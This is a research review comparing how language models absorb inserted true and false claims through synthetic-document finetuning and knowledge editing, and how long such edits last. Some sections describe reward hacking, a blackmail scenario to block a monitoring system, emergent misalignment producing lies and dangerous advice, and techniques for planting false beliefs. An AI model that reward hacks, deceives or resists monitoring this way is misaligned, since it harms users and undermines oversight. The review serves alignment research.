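Across several families of models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, larger models adopted the same six false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones. This counts against the idea that a better model of the world makes falsehoods harder to insert. However, larger models also learn more from the same amount of text, which could hide some resistance to false claims.

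Outside evidence was the only challenge that reliably reduced belief. When a simulated web search returned a description of what really happened, SDF models often gave up the inserted claim. But unedited models accepted the false description about as readily when a search returned it, so the result reflects how models treat search results more than how firmly they hold inserted claims.

### Prior probability predicts success

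The differences between the four groups suggest that SDF works better for claims to which the model already assigns a higher probability. To test this, Slocum and colleagues gave the unedited model multiple-choice questions with one answer that fitted the false version of a claim and one that fitted the truth. They scaled the two answers' probabilities to sum to 1, then averaged the natural logarithm of the false answer's probability across questions. For example, false-answer probabilities of 0.2 and 0.01 on two questions have logarithms of −1.6 and −4.6, which average −3.1.

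They then fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts, from this average alone, how often the model will follow the claim after SDF. On most tests the curve had an r² near 0.6, meaning its total squared error was about 60% lower than if the average success rate had been predicted for all 24 claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a much weaker predictor than the probabilities it assigns to answers.

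This is strong evidence that prior belief matters, but with only 24 claims, the size of the effect is uncertain. The analysis also can't separate a claim's own probability from its fit with the model's other beliefs. For example, the model may assign a low probability to inverse-cube gravity because of what it has learned about orbits.

The curve also can't show whether truth has an effect, since nearly all the claims on it are false. Researchers could test for one by inserting true claims with the same method and adding them to the plot. If true claims did better than false ones with the same prior probability, being true would have helped in some way that the model's prior beliefs don't explain. If they fell on the same curve, prior belief would be enough to explain their success.

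In such a plot, high scores for the post-cutoff claims after SDF partly reflect where the model started. The real events were surprising, so the unedited model already favoured many of the false answers.

### Twenty true claims beside twenty false ones

Slocum and colleagues inserted true claims in one experiment to study how models represent inserted claims internally. They used truth probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to separate true statements from false ones.

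They trained their standard probe on 200 statements about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company, then applied it to statements about the inserted claims. After either SDF or prompting, the probe usually classed the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except when the claim was egregious. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, and models often dropped prompted claims when challenged. The standard probe may therefore detect which answer the model currently treats as correct, regardless of what its weights store.

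A stricter probe needed examples of inserted falsehoods to learn from. The experimenters inserted 20 false and 20 true claims into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, with 40,000 documents for each. They added 20 topics on which they had inserted nothing, making 60 in all. They trained a linear probe on 59 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every topic. The probe computes

$$P(\text{true}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

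where h is the vector of activations at layer 15, and training chooses the direction w and the constant b. A single direction has to work for every topic. The experimenters call the probe adversarial because its training labels mark the inserted falsehoods as false, so it can use any trace that gives them away.

If every inserted claim were false, the probe could succeed by detecting that the model had recently learned something from synthetic documents. Inserting 20 true claims in the same way prevents this, because recent learning no longer distinguishes false claims from true ones. This shortcut does help the probe, which caught more of the false pre-cutoff claims in a version without the true insertions.

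Even with the true insertions included, the probe detected most of the false ones. So after equal amounts of training, the model still represented most false claims differently from true ones. This result is the closest the study comes to a direct comparison of true and false insertions.

To find out what the probe was detecting, the experimenters broke down the direction of a similar probe with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into features people can often interpret. Some of the features that counted against a statement respond to conspiracy theories, false geography and impossible "what if" questions. These features suggest that the model still associated some inserted claims with falsehood or fantasy.

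Other features counted in a statement's favour when it concerned something normal or conventional, which may have more to do with writing style. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages, and often presented their claims as unexpected but true. If documents about false claims did this more than documents about true ones, the probe could have separated the two by tone. Slocum and colleagues therefore caution that a detectable difference does not necessarily mean the model disbelieves a claim.

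The probe missed every false post-cutoff claim and three of the five false pre-cutoff claims. It probably missed the post-cutoff claims because nothing in the model's earlier training described how the Syrian uprising ended, so there was no conflict to detect. The false outcomes were also less surprising than the true ones, and a probe that treated normality as a sign of truth would tend to accept them. The three missed pre-cutoff claims contradicted reports in the training data, but each contradicted only one recent event that the model may have seen described relatively few times.

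Conflict with the model's existing knowledge fits this pattern better than the truth of the claim does. In most of the cases the probe caught, the claim conflicted with what the model had already learned. Where there was no such conflict, true and false insertions looked alike, as belief revision theory predicts. The sample is small, though, and SDF can affect the probes. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on falsehoods makes true and false statements in general harder to separate with a linear probe. This can't explain all the misses, because the adversarial probe remained accurate on topics the experimenters had not edited.

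The experiment does not compare how the two kinds of claim spread. Slocum and colleagues' appendices confirm that the true claims went through the same pipeline, but the downstream tasks, causal implications, Fermi estimates and debates cover only the original 24 claims. It is unknown whether a true insertion would have done better on any of them.

Testing this would be fairly easy. One of the study's tests already shows the model full descriptions of the true and false versions side by side, and the experimenters could generate true documents from the former. For most of the 24 claims, the model already knows the truth, so inserting it again would show little. The post-cutoff events are the useful ones, but there are only five. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* has many more claims to draw on, with a bank of about 10,000 false claims in the same four groups, each with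 a matching true claim. So far, the true claims have served mainly to stop the model from treating anything in the special tag as false.

### Belief or pretence

A model can also act as if a claim were true because it is playing a role. When Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that the false description was true, it scored well on both open and multiple-choice questions, though nobody would say that its beliefs had changed. SDF may also teach the model a role, that of answering questions about Kansas as the documents' writers would. Andreas's argument that models imitate many authors makes this a reasonable worry.

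The experimenters reply with three results. In one, a model told to pretend the claim was true followed it much less when also told to scrutinise its reasoning, while SDF models barely changed. But the pretending model may have dropped the instruction to pretend in order to obey the newer one, and the SDF models had no such instruction to drop.

Their second test avoids this problem by making the false answer harmful, which gives a model that is only pretending to believe the claim a reason to stop, even without being told to. The pretending model followed subtle and pre-cutoff claims much less often than the SDF model did. This is better evidence of belief, but it depends on the model prioritizing harm avoidance over staying in character, which not every model does.

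In the third experiment, the researchers trained a model on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer followed the claims. Notices saying that documents were false had no such effect on most claims, so a model seems to avoid believing claims when it can treat them as part of a role separate from its ordinary answers. If ordinary SDF had taught only such a role, the model should also have stopped following the claims outside the documents.

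*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* trains Qwen3-8B on documents about many claims, with each claim in a tag before its document. The experimenters then put a claim the model has never seen in the tag. They count an answer as a success if it uses the claim without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, the original model succeeded 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

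This model has learned a general habit of treating the contents of the tag as its own knowledge, but its weights don't contain the new claim. Yet on causal implications and Fermi estimates it came close to models trained on the claim itself, except for post-cutoff claims, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. Passing those tests therefore doesn't show that a model has stored the claim in its weights. The models trained on a specific claim did better when a question assumed the opposite and when a user repeatedly pushed back.

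Resistance to challenge may thus be the more informative test, but it would compare true and false insertions unfairly. A critic can raise real contradictions against the Kansas claim but has to invent them for a true claim, so a model might hold on to the true claim only because the arguments against it are worse. A fair version would use the same general objections for both, such as asking whether the model is sure.

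### An inserted belief that didn't steer later training

Even a belief that survives all these tests may not affect what the model learns next. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested this with reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Earlier research had found that models that learn to reward hack can start behaving badly in unrelated situations, such as by cooperating with malicious users or undermining oversight. Telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case can prevent this wider misbehavior. Jose and Stastny tested whether training the model on documents beforehand could also prevent it.

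They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. The documents totalled 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. After training, the model expressed this belief far more often on every kind of belief test, including debates and hostile prompts. It also judged its own reward hacking more favourably.

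Jose and Stastny next rewarded the model for passing incorrect tests on 103 programming problems, which taught it to cheat. They scored its misbehaviour as an average of ten measures. Across separate training runs, models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without the documents and between 0.37 and 0.55 with them, so the documents seem to have made the misbehaviour worse. A permutation test gives p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with so few runs. Putting the same idea in the prompt during training did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

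Part of the gap existed before the model learned to cheat, because the documents alone had made it behave worse in a scenario where it could use blackmail to stop the installation of a monitoring system. The gap remained when Jose and Stastny excluded that scenario (p = 0.016).

Documents could steer later learning when they created a link the model didn't already have. In a control experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat doesn't normally change how the model answers ethical questions, but a model trained on these documents gave many more answers based on consequences once it learned to cheat. The documents had little effect on their own.

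Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can add a new association but does not easily override an old one, even when the model's answers suggest it has. Their evidence comes from one model and one set of problems. They also suggest that the documents may have strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misbehaviour. A larger or better-designed set of documents might work. Anthropic combines SDF with other training to align its models.

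"Reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement, so the result may not carry over to facts. If it does, whether a claim is new or replaces an old one would matter more than whether it is true. True and false claims about events after the training cutoff would both add something new. A correction would have to override an old association, as a corruption does, and could be equally shallow.

Experimenters could check this by taking a model that has learned to bake cakes at 450°F and training it on documents about an invented pastry. The documents would say that the pastry bakes 50 degrees cooler than a cake, but would never give a temperature. Experimenters could then ask the model how hot the oven should be for the pastry. A model that had fully adopted the cake claim should answer 400°F, while one that had learned only to repeat it might answer 300°F.

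## What false insertions do to a model's other beliefs and behaviour

Inserting the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F might also change a model's answers to questions unrelated to baking. If false insertions did this kind of damage and true ones didn't, the two would differ even if both spread equally well to related facts. But most studies of such damage insert only false claims, so they can't show that falsehood causes it.

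### Three false claims and their consequences

*What happens when you train models on false facts* used SDF to insert three claims, one at a time, into Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights. The claims were the one about baking cakes, that a new dwarf planet was discovered in 2024, and that the result of a mathematical expression depends on where in the world someone works it out.

For each claim, the author wrote 20 "downstream" statements that the claim makes more likely without implying them. One for the dwarf planet was that schools updated their science curricula in 2025. The author added the negations of these statements and a set of unrelated control statements, then used a truth probe to estimate how far each model believed them. The probe's direction is the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. The table gives the average change in belief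 after training, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Claim | Model | Claim itself | Downstream statements | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Cakes | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematics | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| Mathematics | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

In the smaller model, belief in the downstream statements rose for all three claims. In the larger one, it rose only for the claim about mathematics. But the smaller model's belief in the unrelated control statements shifted too, so the wider rise doesn't show that its beliefs were better connected. Its beliefs also didn't move coherently. For the cake claim, the statements became more probable by 0.27, but their negations became less probable by only 0.06, when the two changes should have been equal.

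The 8B result seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a 70B model used the cake claim in indirect reasoning after SDF. But they scored written answers, while this study examined activations on isolated statements. A model may work out a consequence when answering a question without having stored it beforehand.

The author also found that statements with a very low or very high starting probability moved the most, usually towards the middle. The rank correlation between starting probability and change was −0.67 for downstream statements. The limits of the scale explain part of this trend, since a statement that starts at 0.02 has almost no room to fall, but they don't explain all of it, because the control statements showed no such trend.

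### Telling true statements from false ones

The same study tested whether the insertions had damaged the models' grasp of plain facts. It used 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall of China is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. These are the 8B model's average scores after each kind of training:

| Training data | True statements | False statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
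| None | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False claim about cakes | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False claim about a dwarf planet | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False claim about mathematics | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Dialogues about booking travel | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Conversations with a helpful assistant | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary mathematics problems | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

On average, the three false claims reduced the difference between true and false statements by 0.15, and by 0.08 in the 3B model. A new probe fitted after training gave the same result, so the reduction wasn't just due to the old probe no longer matching the model's activations.

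The last row of the table weakens the author's conclusion that exposure to false facts makes truth harder to read. Training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced the difference by 0.13, nearly as much as training on the false claims did. In both cases, scores for true statements fell while scores for false ones barely changed. A large change in the kind of text could therefore explain most of the effect. The result for the dwarf planet claim also supports this explanation. The probe already rated that claim at 0.85 before training, so it contradicted little that the 8B model believed, yet training on it reduced the difference by 0.15.

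The amount of text may also matter. The cake claim had 40,000 documents, the planet claim 60,000 and the mathematics claim 80,000. The damage grew in that order in the 8B model, but not in the 3B model. The travel dialogues, with 80,000 examples, did no damage, so quantity alone isn't enough to cause it. The study lacks the most useful control, a set of synthetic documents about a true claim.

### Minerals and rivers that don't exist

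SDF might also make a model more credulous. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested this with names instead of statements. The experimenters asked Qwen3-8B whether something was real or fictional, began its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the next word:

$$p(e)=\frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

The first set paired 24 invented names with real ones of the same type, such as the mineral orrenite with olivine and the Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. The second paired well-known fiction with real counterparts, such as Hogwarts with Eton College. The score for each set is the average p(e) for the real names minus the average for the fictional ones, so a model that separates them perfectly scores 1.

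| Model | Well-known fiction: score | Invented names: score | Invented names: average p(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| SDF on one false claim (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |
| Trained to accept claims in a tag | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |

Models trained on a single false claim gave invented names a 34% probability of being real, up from under 1%. They were still just as sure that real things were real, and they still recognised most of the famous fiction as fiction. Their scores on three tests of general ability hardly changed, so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the damage.

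The model that accepts claims in a tag was trained on almost 500,000 documents, about 50 times as many as each single-claim model, yet was fooled less often. The amount of false text therefore can't be the main cause of models being fooled. The model may have learned to be credulous only when a prompt contains a tag. The training data also included ordinary conversations and documents about true claims.

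No model in this test trained on true claims alone, so it is unclear whether they would do the same damage. Synthetic documents are full of unfamiliar names presented as real, and a model trained on thousands of them may learn that an unfamiliar name probably refers to something real. If so, documents about a real event after the training cutoff would have the same effect.

### From wrong answers to bad behaviour

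Editing can change a model's behaviour as well as its beliefs. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, made ten ROME edits to Llama 3 8B and compared its free-form answers with the original model's. One language model proposed differences, and another tested each one by trying to use it to tell which model had written new answers. The edited model often drifted into talking about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned the Albanian capital, Tirana. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. Tests that measured only the probability of "Yes" or "No" found almost no change.

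Pope and colleagues took their edits from zsRE, whose answers are usually real facts, and didn't compare true edits with false ones. So the change in the model's ethics may have had nothing to do with the edits being false.

More evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. The wider misbehaviour that Jose and Stastny tried to prevent is one example. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that the model began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, nor did training on the same insecure code when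 the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the finding from code to wrong answers. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, with correct and incorrect answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned when trained on the incorrect answers but not the correct ones. After training on incorrect answers about car maintenance, for example, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank.

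This is a matched comparison of true and false training data, but it can't show that falsehood causes the harm. Telling someone never to see a doctor is dangerous as well as false, and a model could learn to be malicious because the advice is dangerous.

### Five degrees of wrongness

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, therefore used false answers that would hurt nobody. They covered school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They had a model answer each question wrongly, then rewrite its answer three times, making it more wrong each time. GPT-4.1-mini rated every answer from 1 to 10 for wrongness, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. Asked where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer is Madrid, a level 3 answer is London, and a level 5 answer is that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico. (As the first two show, neighbouring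 levels can be hard to tell apart.)

They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and on correct answers, then counted each resulting model's misaligned answers to two sets of unrelated questions, one from Betley and colleagues and one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to the Betley questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment rose as the original model's belief in the training answers fell, with correlations above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions. The models kept most of their general abilities, so the misalignment isn't just a result of general damage from fine-tuning.

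The size of the effect for mathematics may depend on how the training was done. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets, including one of wrong solutions to mathematics problems. That dataset produced no misalignment on average on the eight most widely used Betley questions, but it increased deception by 0.31 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase. For a model that already deceived in 50% of cases, this would mean a rise to about 65%. Training on correct or harmless answers to the same questions had almost no effect.

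Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher, and their repeated rewriting may have produced more absurd answers. Results also depend on the model. One of the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, Qwen3.8-27B, barely changed after training on any dataset, possibly because LoRA reached only part of its unusual architecture.

### One fact, told three ways

In a second, more realistic experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues changed one fact at a time, as a knowledge edit does, instead of updating the model with thousands of absurd answers. They started with 20 facts from Wikipedia's current events portal and kept the 12 whose true version Qwen3.6-27B clearly believed. These included Britain's vote to leave the European Union and Germany's legalisation of cannabis, along with a few textbook facts, such as which ocean is the largest.

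For each fact, they wrote 120 questions that didn't assume either outcome, and had a model answer them under three different instructions:

| Dataset | What the model writing the answers was told |
|---|---|
| True | What really happened, and that it knows this with confidence |
| Instructed-false | To answer incorrectly, on the basis of a false claim, and never admit that the claim is false |
| Immersive-false | The story of a world in which the false claim is true, and that it knows this to be so |

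Before fine-tuning, the researchers deleted these instructions, leaving only questions and answers in the training data. They also removed any answer containing a hint that it was wrong.

Models trained on the true datasets gave misaligned answers no more often than the original model did. Models trained on instructed-false data gave more, but the amount varied widely between facts. To explain the variation, the researchers used a truth probe to measure how much belief in the true fact had survived:

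$$\text{surviving belief}=\frac{\text{mean score of true statements}-\text{mean score of false statements}}{\text{standard deviation on unrelated statements}}$$

If the probe's average score is 1.5 for statements that Britain left the EU and 0.5 for statements that it stayed, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the surviving belief is (1.5 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 2. A negative value means that the false statements now score higher on average.

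Every model stated the false claim in its answers, but those whose activations still favoured the truth were more misaligned. The correlation between surviving belief in the truth and misalignment was 0.96 on the Betley questions and 0.77 on the AISI questions. Both correlations are very strong for a dozen facts, although the 0.96 appears to exclude the Pluto fact, where the model was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted.

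The immersive-false datasets caused less misalignment on 11 of the 12 facts. On the twelfth, about mitochondria, the two versions tied on the AISI questions. In most cases, the immersive-false datasets also pushed the surviving belief below zero. This fits the results for SDF, which also surrounds a claim with reasons and consequences.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues conclude that "internal inconsistency", in which a model asserts something it still represents as false, causes the model to become misaligned. If they are right, a claim's falsehood would matter only because models tend to disbelieve false claims.

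### Inconsistency or dishonesty

The first reason to doubt this interpretation is that the two experiments use the probe in ways that are hard to reconcile. In the earlier experiment, which had five levels, training on worse answers left the probe less able to separate those answers from the truth, and misalignment rose. In the later one, on single facts, misalignment was higher when the probe separated true from false better. The inconsistency in the earlier experiment was between the probe and the model's multiple-choice answers, which still favoured the truth, while in the later one it was between the probe and what the model wrote. A model can have one kind of inconsistency without the other, so the two results don't clearly support a single cause.

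Instructed-false data caused more misalignment than immersive-false data even when the surviving belief was the same, so something else about the answers must matter.

One possible explanation is that the model learns to play a dishonest character. If it is trained on confident answers that it can tell are false, an easy way to predict them is to imitate a speaker who lies, and a speaker who lies about Brexit may also lie, manipulate or give harmful advice elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues' "truthful persona" is the same mechanism with a truthful speaker. On this account, a coherent false story does less harm than inconsistent answers because it seems to come from someone sincere but misinformed rather than from a liar.

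Wang and colleagues found direct evidence that such characters exist inside models. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that became more active in misaligned versions of GPT-4o and that normally responds to morally questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad answers described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training causes misalignment by eroding a model's safety training. That can't be the only cause, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests.

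The tests with insecure code also suggest that apparent motives matter, since the same code did much less harm when the user had asked for it. Dubiński and colleagues ran a similar test by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to get trivia obviously wrong and handle everything else truthfully. When GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, it showed no misalignment under a similar but harmless instruction, or under an instruction to answer correctly. With the original instruction, about 12% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, despite the requirement to handle those truthfully. The figure was about 22% when another model had written the false answers.

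An explanation for the lies therefore limits the damage but does not fully remove it. Supporters of the inconsistency account could reply that the model learned to state falsehoods only when it saw the instruction, so the inconsistency was also limited to that context.

GPT-4o became slightly more misaligned from subtly wrong advice than from obviously wrong advice, which also counts against the inconsistency account. If the harm came from the model disbelieving the advice, obvious errors should have been worse, as they were in the experiment with five levels. The result fits better with the model taking on a dishonest character, because subtle errors look more like an attempt to deceive. However, part of the gap may arise because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, which Wang and colleagues classed as incoherent instead of misaligned.

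The idea of a dishonest character gets less support from persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as dishonesty. When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues ran their datasets through the original model, both false versions scored higher than the true ones on dishonesty, manipulativeness and hallucination. But the two false versions scored about the same, although one did more harm. Only their sycophancy scores differed on every fact tested. The researchers chose the traits in advance, so they could have missed the relevant one.

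The difference may instead come from the style of the answers. The instructed-false answers came from a model told to answer incorrectly, which may have changed how it wrote as well as what it claimed. A classifier that only counted words could tell the two false versions apart with 89% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 60% on a fact it hadn't seen, so the instructed-false answers don't all share an obvious style, though they may share subtler patterns.

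The instructions also affect the comparison between true and false data. In the published examples, the model writing true answers was told about the events and that it knew they were true. Those instructions are much closer to the immersive-false ones than to the instructed-false ones, which order the model to answer incorrectly. The best estimate of the effect of falsehood is therefore the difference in results between the true and immersive-false datasets, which is smaller than the difference between true and instructed-false. An appendix to the paper describes the instructed-false data as the only version that misaligned the model.

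The effects of the dishonest character and the inconsistency are hard to separate because an answer the model disbelieves will usually look like a lie. Training a model on false answers from a plainly sincere speaker, such as an assistant working from a faulty encyclopedia, could separate them. If the model kept the true belief but behaved well, then inconsistency alone wouldn't cause misalignment.

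Another test could use the finding that a few hundred harmless examples reverse emergent misalignment. After training a model to say that Britain voted to remain, researchers could fine-tune it on 200 good answers about other subjects. If the model stopped misbehaving but still made the false claim and still represented it as false, that would be strong evidence for the character explanation.

### True updates that a model disbelieves

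Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model treats an update that contradicts its knowledge as a false claim, even if the update is true. If they are right, true updates could also misalign a model.

The experiment doesn't test whether training a model on a truth it disbelieves does harm. The researchers chose facts whose true version the model already believed, so each true dataset agreed with the model and each false dataset contradicted it. The candidates they dropped were events after the training cutoff. On these, the probe ranked the true statement above the false one in at most 40% of comparisons, which suggests that the model leaned towards the false version. Training on the true outcomes of those events would have tested this question.

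The three explanations make different predictions about the missing cases:

| Training claim | Falsehood itself does the harm | Inconsistency does the harm | A dishonest character does the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and believed | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| False and disbelieved | Harm | Harm | Harm |
| True but disbelieved | No harm | Harm, if the old belief survives | Harm, if the answers look like lies |
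| False but believed | Harm | No harm | No harm |

Neither fine-tuning nor ROME uses information about whether a claim is true, so falsehood itself probably does not cause the harm. In principle, a true update that the model disbelieves should do as much damage as an equally disbelieved falsehood written in the same style.

In practice, true updates should usually affect a model's other beliefs and behaviour less than false ones do. Many don't contradict anything. A model that learns that Britain has a new prime minister can keep its belief about the old one, as long as the training text gives dates. A true claim also tends to have more support among the model's other beliefs, so the old answer is less likely to survive. The riskiest true updates would be those that correct a well-supported misconception without explaining why the old answer was wrong.

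A good first test of this would be to take one of Slocum and colleagues' post-cutoff events and compare training a model on the surprising truth with training it on the expected falsehood. If the truth caused more misalignment, a claim's fit with the model's existing beliefs would matter more than whether it was true. But a model's belief about an event it has never read about is probably weak, and training might erase it too easily for either claim to cause much misalignment.

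A stronger test could build on Hase and colleagues' idea of planting an error and then correcting it. A researcher could use SDF to make a model believe that Britain voted to remain, check with a probe that it really favours this version, and then fine-tune it on short, unexplained answers saying that Britain voted to leave. If the model then became misaligned while answering correctly about Brexit, false fine-tuning answers couldn't be the cause.

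## How long inserted facts last and whether the old fact survives

An edited model can give a false answer about Brexit while its activations still favour the true one, so it might later return to the true answer. Further training on unrelated text could gradually erase the edit, and training on the opposite claim could reverse it. Even without more training, the old fact may remain in weights that the edit didn't change, and an unusual prompt could make the model state it.

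An edit can be stable in one of these ways and not in the others. For example, a model might keep placing the Space Needle in Paris through long unrelated training, even though the weights that used to produce "Seattle" are intact. If truth makes facts more stable, true insertions should outlast false ones, truths should be harder to train away than errors, and old truths should survive beneath edits more often than old errors.

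### Strange facts that outlast ordinary ones

Sun, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models*, wrote five false paragraphs, each with four to six keywords that contradict common knowledge. One of them dates the appearance of mammals to 79 million years ago. They produced 200 phrasings of each paragraph and inserted one paragraph at a time into PaLM-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, during its fine-tuning on instructions and answers. Each insertion replaced one of the two examples in a training batch.

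After the last insertion, ordinary fine-tuning continued for 10,000 steps. Forgetting was fast at first and then levelled off. At the end, the model could still predict at least some of the keywords from the words before them, even when it had seen the paragraph only ten times.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues also put the same keywords into "mundane" paragraphs, where they made sense, and randomly shuffled the words of the false paragraphs. The model forgot both kinds of text much sooner than it forgot the false paragraphs.

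This counts against the simple view that true claims last longer. If claims last because the rest of the model's knowledge supports them, the mundane paragraphs should have lasted longest, and the ones that contradict common knowledge should have faded first.

True facts could still have a subtler advantage. The mundane paragraphs are sensible but not necessarily true, so the experiment compares claims that fit what the model already knows with claims that conflict with it. It also tests whether the model can complete a paragraph's wording, which it might do without accepting the claim. Finally, the argument from neighbouring facts predicts that a falsehood will erode as a model learns more about the same subject. The experiment barely tested this, because instruction data rarely mentions the evolution of mammals.

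Surprise may explain part of the result. Each training step raises a word's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. The score of a keyword that starts at a probability of 0.0001 rises about ten times as much as that of one that starts at 0.9, so a surprising paragraph changes the weights more. But jumbled text is also surprising, and the model forgot it quickly.

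The false paragraphs may also have lasted because later training didn't interfere with them. The weight changes from a false paragraph and from the instruction data were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.003, compared with 0.88 for two successive blocks of ten insertions. The memory was easy to remove on purpose. When Sun and colleagues kept only the largest 15% of weight changes, trimming the rest every 500 steps, the model lost nearly all of the false paragraph but learned the instruction task about as well. The memory seems more likely to have lasted because nothing disturbed it than because the model's other beliefs supported it.

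The false paragraphs also affected the model's other answers, though not coherently. After learning the one about mammals, the model gave 79 as their running speed and even their DNA content. Mundane paragraphs had much less of this effect. Models abandoned the most implausible SDF claims most easily when challenged, so even a claim that is hard to forget may not withstand a challenge.

### Edits after later fine-tuning

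Developers often fine-tune a model after editing it, and this usually weakens the edits. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited four models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, then fine-tuned them on commonsense questions or on questions that require combining several facts. The edits generally decayed across 254 combinations of model, method and data. In Llama 2, for example, LoRA training cut the success rate of 1,000 AlphaEdit edits from 93% to 50%, and fine-tuning all the weights cut it to 24%.

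AlphaEdit's edits were usually more fragile than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit writes in directions that the model's existing knowledge barely uses, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can change those directions freely because doing so doesn't hurt performance on the new task. Having little overlap with later training seemed to protect a fact in Sun and colleagues' experiment but may have made AlphaEdit's facts easier to erase, so overlap alone doesn't predict which facts last.

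The study wasn't designed to compare true and false edits, but its mostly true zsRE edits can be roughly compared with its false CounterFact ones. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA training lowered the zsRE score by 30 points and the CounterFact score by only 5, which makes the true edits look less durable. But Cheng and colleagues point out that the scoring probably causes this gap, because only the zsRE test requires the model to produce the new answer.

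They also followed individual edits and measured the share of successful ones that later training undid. These are the results for GPT-J, in percent:

| Editing method and later training | True targets (zsRE) | False targets (CounterFact) |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits, LoRA | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits, LoRA | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits, all weights | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 edits, LoRA | 5.8 | 4.3 |
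| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, LoRA | 25.3 | 3.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits, all weights | 9.9 | 18.2 |

With MEMIT, the model lost more of the false edits, even though CounterFact's test is easier to pass. With AlphaEdit, it lost more of the false edits in some comparisons and more of the true ones in others, by wide margins.

Some of the paper's figures also look wrong. With one variant of LoRA, it reports that the success rate of AlphaEdit's zsRE edits falls by 66 points, but also that none of the edits were undone. Cheng and colleagues also report that fine-tuning only some layers erases more edits than fine-tuning all of them, but the all-layer scores they give for Llama 2, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to scores they list elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. The general finding that edits decay is much more reliable than any fine comparison between datasets.

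How long an edit lasts may depend more on how common the new answer is than on whether it is true. When Cheng and colleagues read through examples, the edits that lasted tended to have frequent words as their new answers, such as "English" and "Islam", and the ones that vanished tended to have rarer words, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi.

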